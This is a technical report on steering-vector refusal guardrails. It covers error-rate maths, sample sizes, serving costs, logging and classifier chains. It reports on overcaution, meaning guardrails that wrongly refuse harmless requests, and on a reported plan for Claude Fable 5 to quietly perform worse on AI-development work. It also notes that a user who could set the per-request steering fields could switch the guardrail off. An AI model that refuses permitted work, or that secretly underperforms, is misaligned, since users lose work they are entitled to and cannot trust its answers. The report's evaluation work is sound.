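Acceptable error rates depend on how common barred requests are. Lee and colleagues found that CAST on Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of barred requests and 2.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, a service that receives a million requests a day, 1% of them barred, would make $10{,}000 \times 0.833 = 8{,}330$ correct refusals and $990{,}000 \times 0.024 = 23{,}760$ wrong ones each day. Only about 26% of its refusals would be correct.

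In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are barred, $r$ the refusal rate on barred requests and $f$ the refusal rate on harmless ones,

$$\text{share of refusals that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same guardrail looks much better where barred requests are more common:

| Per million requests | 1% barred | 10% barred |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals | 8,330 | 83,300 |
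| Wrong refusals | 23,760 | 21,600 |
| Barred requests answered | 1,670 | 16,700 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 26% | 79% |

Some of these refusals would happen without the guardrail. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of the barred prompts and 1.0% of the harmless ones. If 1% of prompts are barred, that would come to 1,930 right and 9,900 wrong refusals a day. Steering would add 6,400 right refusals and 13,860 wrong ones, or about two wrong refusals for every right one. An operator might accept that ratio for blocking dangerous requests, but probably not for enforcing a rule against legal advice.

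By the same formula, when 1% of requests are for barred content, at least half of the refusals will be correct only if the guardrail refuses no more than about 0.84% of harmless requests. That is roughly a third of the measured rate.

This calculation should weight borderline requests by their share of the traffic. If 5% of harmless requests were borderline and the guardrail refused 20% of those, the overall rate would be $0.95 \times 2.4\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 3.28\%$, and wrong refusals would rise to about 32,500 a day. Estimating the overall rate requires both XSTest and Alpaca scores, because XSTest alone would overstate it and Alpaca alone would understate it.

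### How much a test of 500 prompts can show

The 2.4% comes from 12 refusals in 500 harmless prompts, and another 500 prompts could easily have produced 8 or 18. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.024$, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs from 1.38% to 4.15%. For the service with a million requests a day, this means:

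| | 1% barred | 10% barred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals a day | 13,600 to 41,100 | 12,400 to 37,300 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 17% to 38% | 69% to 87% |

The operator can't tell from the test whether one refusal in six is correct or more than one in three. Uncertainty about how often the guardrail refuses barred prompts matters less. It refused 375 of 450 in the test, which gives an interval of about 80% to 86% for the refusal rate. If 1% of prompts are barred, that amounts to 8,000 to 8,600 correct refusals a day.

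Estimating the refusal rate on harmless prompts to within half a percentage point would take about 3,600 prompts. If a guardrail refuses none of $n$ harmless prompts, its true refusal rate on such prompts could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 500 prompts that is 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 wrong refusals a day. An operator who can tolerate only 0.1% needs to test at least 3,000 prompts and must see no wrong refusals among them.

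These intervals assume that the prompts are independent and drawn at random from the product's traffic. Alpaca instructions are not such a sample for most products, and ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions. Where privacy rules allow, the best source of harmless test prompts is the product's own past requests.

### Comparisons and checks for damage

Running every version on the same prompts lets the operator count how many replies changed in each direction. On Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5 to 12 in 500. If steering added seven refusals and removed none, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.6% of the time if additions and removals were equally likely. If steering added ten and removed three, the net rise would be the same, but the probability would be about 9%, which is much weaker evidence that steering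 caused the rise.

The operator should tune the system prompt as much as the vector, on the same development data. The operator should also test the gate with a fixed refusal message in place of steering. Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' figures, the fixed message would have worked about as well as steering. If the same is true of the operator's system, the vector adds risk for little benefit.

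Capability tests should include a benchmark that requires several written steps, such as GSM8K, alongside MMLU, because O'Brien and colleagues saw Llama's arithmetic scores collapse while its MMLU score fell much less. Someone also has to read complete replies, especially to requests that open the gate. When Ramp Labs, the research group of a finance-software company, steered a Qwen model, it found that only a narrow band of layers and strengths was useful. Past that band, the model switched to Mandarin, which counting refusals by matching phrases would not detect.

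The final test has to run on the software that will serve the product. *vLLM Hook v1* describes a workflow in which the builder finds the settings outside vLLM and then loads them into it through a configuration file. A different chat template or a compressed copy of the weights can also change the activations, and small changes may matter. In Lee and colleagues' legal-topic demonstration, the model would have refused the harmless dog story if the story's score had been 4% lower.

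### Running costs and serving software

Adding a vector takes almost no arithmetic. Vectors for all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, at two bytes per number, occupy about a quarter of a megabyte. Most of the overhead comes from interrupting software optimized to run without interruptions.

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering slows generation, using their own steering software, which runs on vLLM. They ran a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on one A6000 GPU. The table shows the drop in tokens generated per second compared with unsteered vLLM, for answers of up to 128 or 2,048 tokens.

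| Steering | Single request, 128 | Single request, 2,048 | Batch, 128 | Batch, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The paper calls the overhead modest throughout, which is fair for large batches but not for a single user who waits a third longer or more. The delay before the first token grew only from 45 to 51 milliseconds with all layers steered. The percentage overhead would probably be smaller on a larger model, because each layer does more computation between interruptions. The test used vectors of zeros to keep the answers the same length, so the figures don't include any time saved by short refusals. They also don't include the time a gate would add.

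Steering with research software is much slower. In the same test, with long answers and all layers steered, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second. Two older steering libraries that run on Hugging Face's Transformers library, pyreft and repeng, generated 653 and 317. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, report a similar gap for IBM's plug-in. Steering Phi-3 Mini took 2.712 seconds on vLLM, compared with 2.672 seconds without steering and 25.122 seconds for steering in the Hugging Face library. Both teams timed their own software, so operators should repeat the measurements on the model and hardware they plan to use.

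According to *vLLM Hook v1*, standard vLLM lacks the hooks that steering needs, and IBM's plug-in adds them for offline jobs and live serving. By default, the plug-in keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server can replay quickly.

A server usually processes many users' requests in one batch, and a conditional guardrail should steer only some of them. For request $r$ in the batch, the software has to compute

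$$h'_r = h_r + g_r\,\alpha_r v_r$$

with a separate gate decision, strength and vector for each request. The plug-in allows this, since each request can override the configured method, strength, layers and vector. The operator's server should set those fields itself, because a user who could set them could turn the guardrail off. None of the plug-in's listed examples uses a probe to switch steering on, so a builder would have to write that link. EasySteer can trigger steering by token, position or context. Its published timings steer every token, however, so they don't show the speed of a mixed batch.

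Serving software often stores its computations for an opening that many prompts share, such as the system prompt, and reuses them for other requests. If steering has changed the activations of those tokens, the stored values are wrong for an unsteered request. CAST avoids this on the first turn because it adds the vector only after the model has processed the prompt. But its steered reply becomes part of the next turn's prompt, so the builder should test what the server reuses on that turn.

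IBM's AISteer360 toolkit (Miehling et al.) is convenient for developing a guardrail because it already includes CAST. The legal-topic demonstration loads its model through the Hugging Face library, so its speed is a poor guide to speed in production.

### Logs and signs of drift

The same demonstration prints the gate's layer, score, threshold and decision for every prompt, and these fields are a good basis for a production log. The operator should add the versions of the model, vector and serving software, the steering strength, and whether the reply was a refusal. With this information, an engineer can reproduce the problem behind a complaint and see whether the gate or the vector caused it.

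Saving the activations as well would let the operator test a new gate on old traffic, but it would take storage space. One activation of 4,096 numbers fills about 8 kilobytes. At a million requests a day, saving only the activation for the last token of each prompt would take about 8 gigabytes a day. Saving activations for all the tokens would take about 1.6 terabytes a day if prompts averaged 200 tokens. IBM's *vLLM.hook* repository has a last-token mode whose delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, and it can write the data to disk in the background.

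Keeping users' text can also lead organizations to restrict their use of a model. Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its Claude Fable 5 model for up to 30 days to run safety classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this data retention. Logging only scores avoids part of the problem, but then nobody can check whether a refusal was right.

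The daily refusal rate is the easiest sign of drift to watch, but it can rise either because users send more barred requests or because the guardrail gets worse and wrongly refuses more allowed ones. In the example with 1% barred, the guardrail refuses about 32,100 requests a day. That total would rise to about 34,100 if barred requests went from 1% to 1.25% of traffic, or if the wrong-refusal rate went from 2.4% to 2.6%.

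The operator can tell these cases apart with two more checks. The first is to send a fixed set of test prompts through the live system every day. If the scores on these prompts change, the model or software has changed. If only the scores on real traffic change, users are sending different requests. The second is to have reviewers label a random sample of refusals as right or wrong. With 200 labels, they can estimate the share of refusals that are right to within about six percentage points.

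Missed requests are harder to find. In the example, the model answers 1,670 barred requests among nearly 968,000 answers, so a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain fewer than two on average. Reviewers will find more by reading answers that scored close to the threshold or that a separate classifier flagged, though such a sample can't give an unbiased miss rate.

### Combining steering with classifiers

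An input classifier can run before steering, and an output classifier can check the resulting text. *vLLM Hook v1* calls a chain of separate models a cascaded guardrail, as opposed to a guardrail that reads the main model's internal states. Ko and Chen compared the running time of the two designs for detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes). On IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, reading the model's attention added about 1% to the running time, and an extra call to a language model added about 9%.

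An internal gate that needs little compute can therefore screen all requests and send only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Suppose the gate flags 83.3% of barred requests and 2.4% of harmless ones, and the classifier confirms 95% of the barred requests it receives but only 10% of the harmless ones. At a million requests a day with 1% barred, the classifier would run on only 3.2% of traffic and would confirm about 7,910 barred and 2,380 harmless requests. About 77% of the flags would then be right, up from 26% with the gate alone, but the system would miss about 420 more barred requests. These classifier rates are invented, and real ones could be worse, because the harmless requests that the gate wrongly flags are likely to be the difficult ones.

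The operator can send clear violations to a fixed refusal and steer only where a refusal in the model's own words is useful. An output classifier then catches harmful replies that got past the gate, including those to innocent-looking prompts. If it stopped 80% of the replies to the 1,670 missed requests, about 330 would remain. But if it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless answers, it would block another 4,800 a day. The acceptance test should therefore cover the whole chain as well as each part.

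For toxicity, steering and an output filter work well together. Steering makes insults rarer, so the filter has fewer replies to block or regenerate. The filter's decisions also show how often steering failed, provided the builder didn't use the same classifier to tune the vector.

### Who can apply steering, and who has reported using it

Steering can protect a hosted service, but it can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded. Only someone who runs the weights can apply steering or let others apply it through a service, and anyone who holds the weights can remove it by running the model without the added vector. Building a fixed vector into the weights doesn't prevent this, since the holder can edit them again.

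There is little public evidence of steering being used as a production guardrail. The closest case in a developer's own document is the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The original version described new limits on requests about developing frontier language models. The passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes building pretraining pipelines and designing machine-learning chips as examples. The limits would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

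This describes a form of conditional steering, but "such as" leaves open whether Anthropic ever used steering vectors for it. The aim was to make the model less effective at certain work rather than to make it refuse, and users would not have been able to tell. Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that some critics worried the restrictions would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, and that others argued the secrecy made any Anthropic release hard to trust.

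By the next evening, Anthropic had changed the policy. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). In the revised system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that passes such requests to a weaker Opus model instead, and users can see when this happens.

Operators should also compare steering with this kind of fallback, which needs a second model but no steering vector. After a false alarm, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a sensitive gate is easier to tolerate. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi says roughly 5% of ordinary queries trigger Fable's safeguards. A reporter for Understanding AI triggered one by asking "What is protein?"

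Other public uses of steering are demonstrations. Ramp Labs runs a playground where visitors can steer Gemma 3 27B. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how Guide Labs' Steerling-8B can add or suppress concepts while it generates text. Suppressing a concept could serve as a content guardrail, but the article presents it as a feature of the model, not as a safeguard in a running product.
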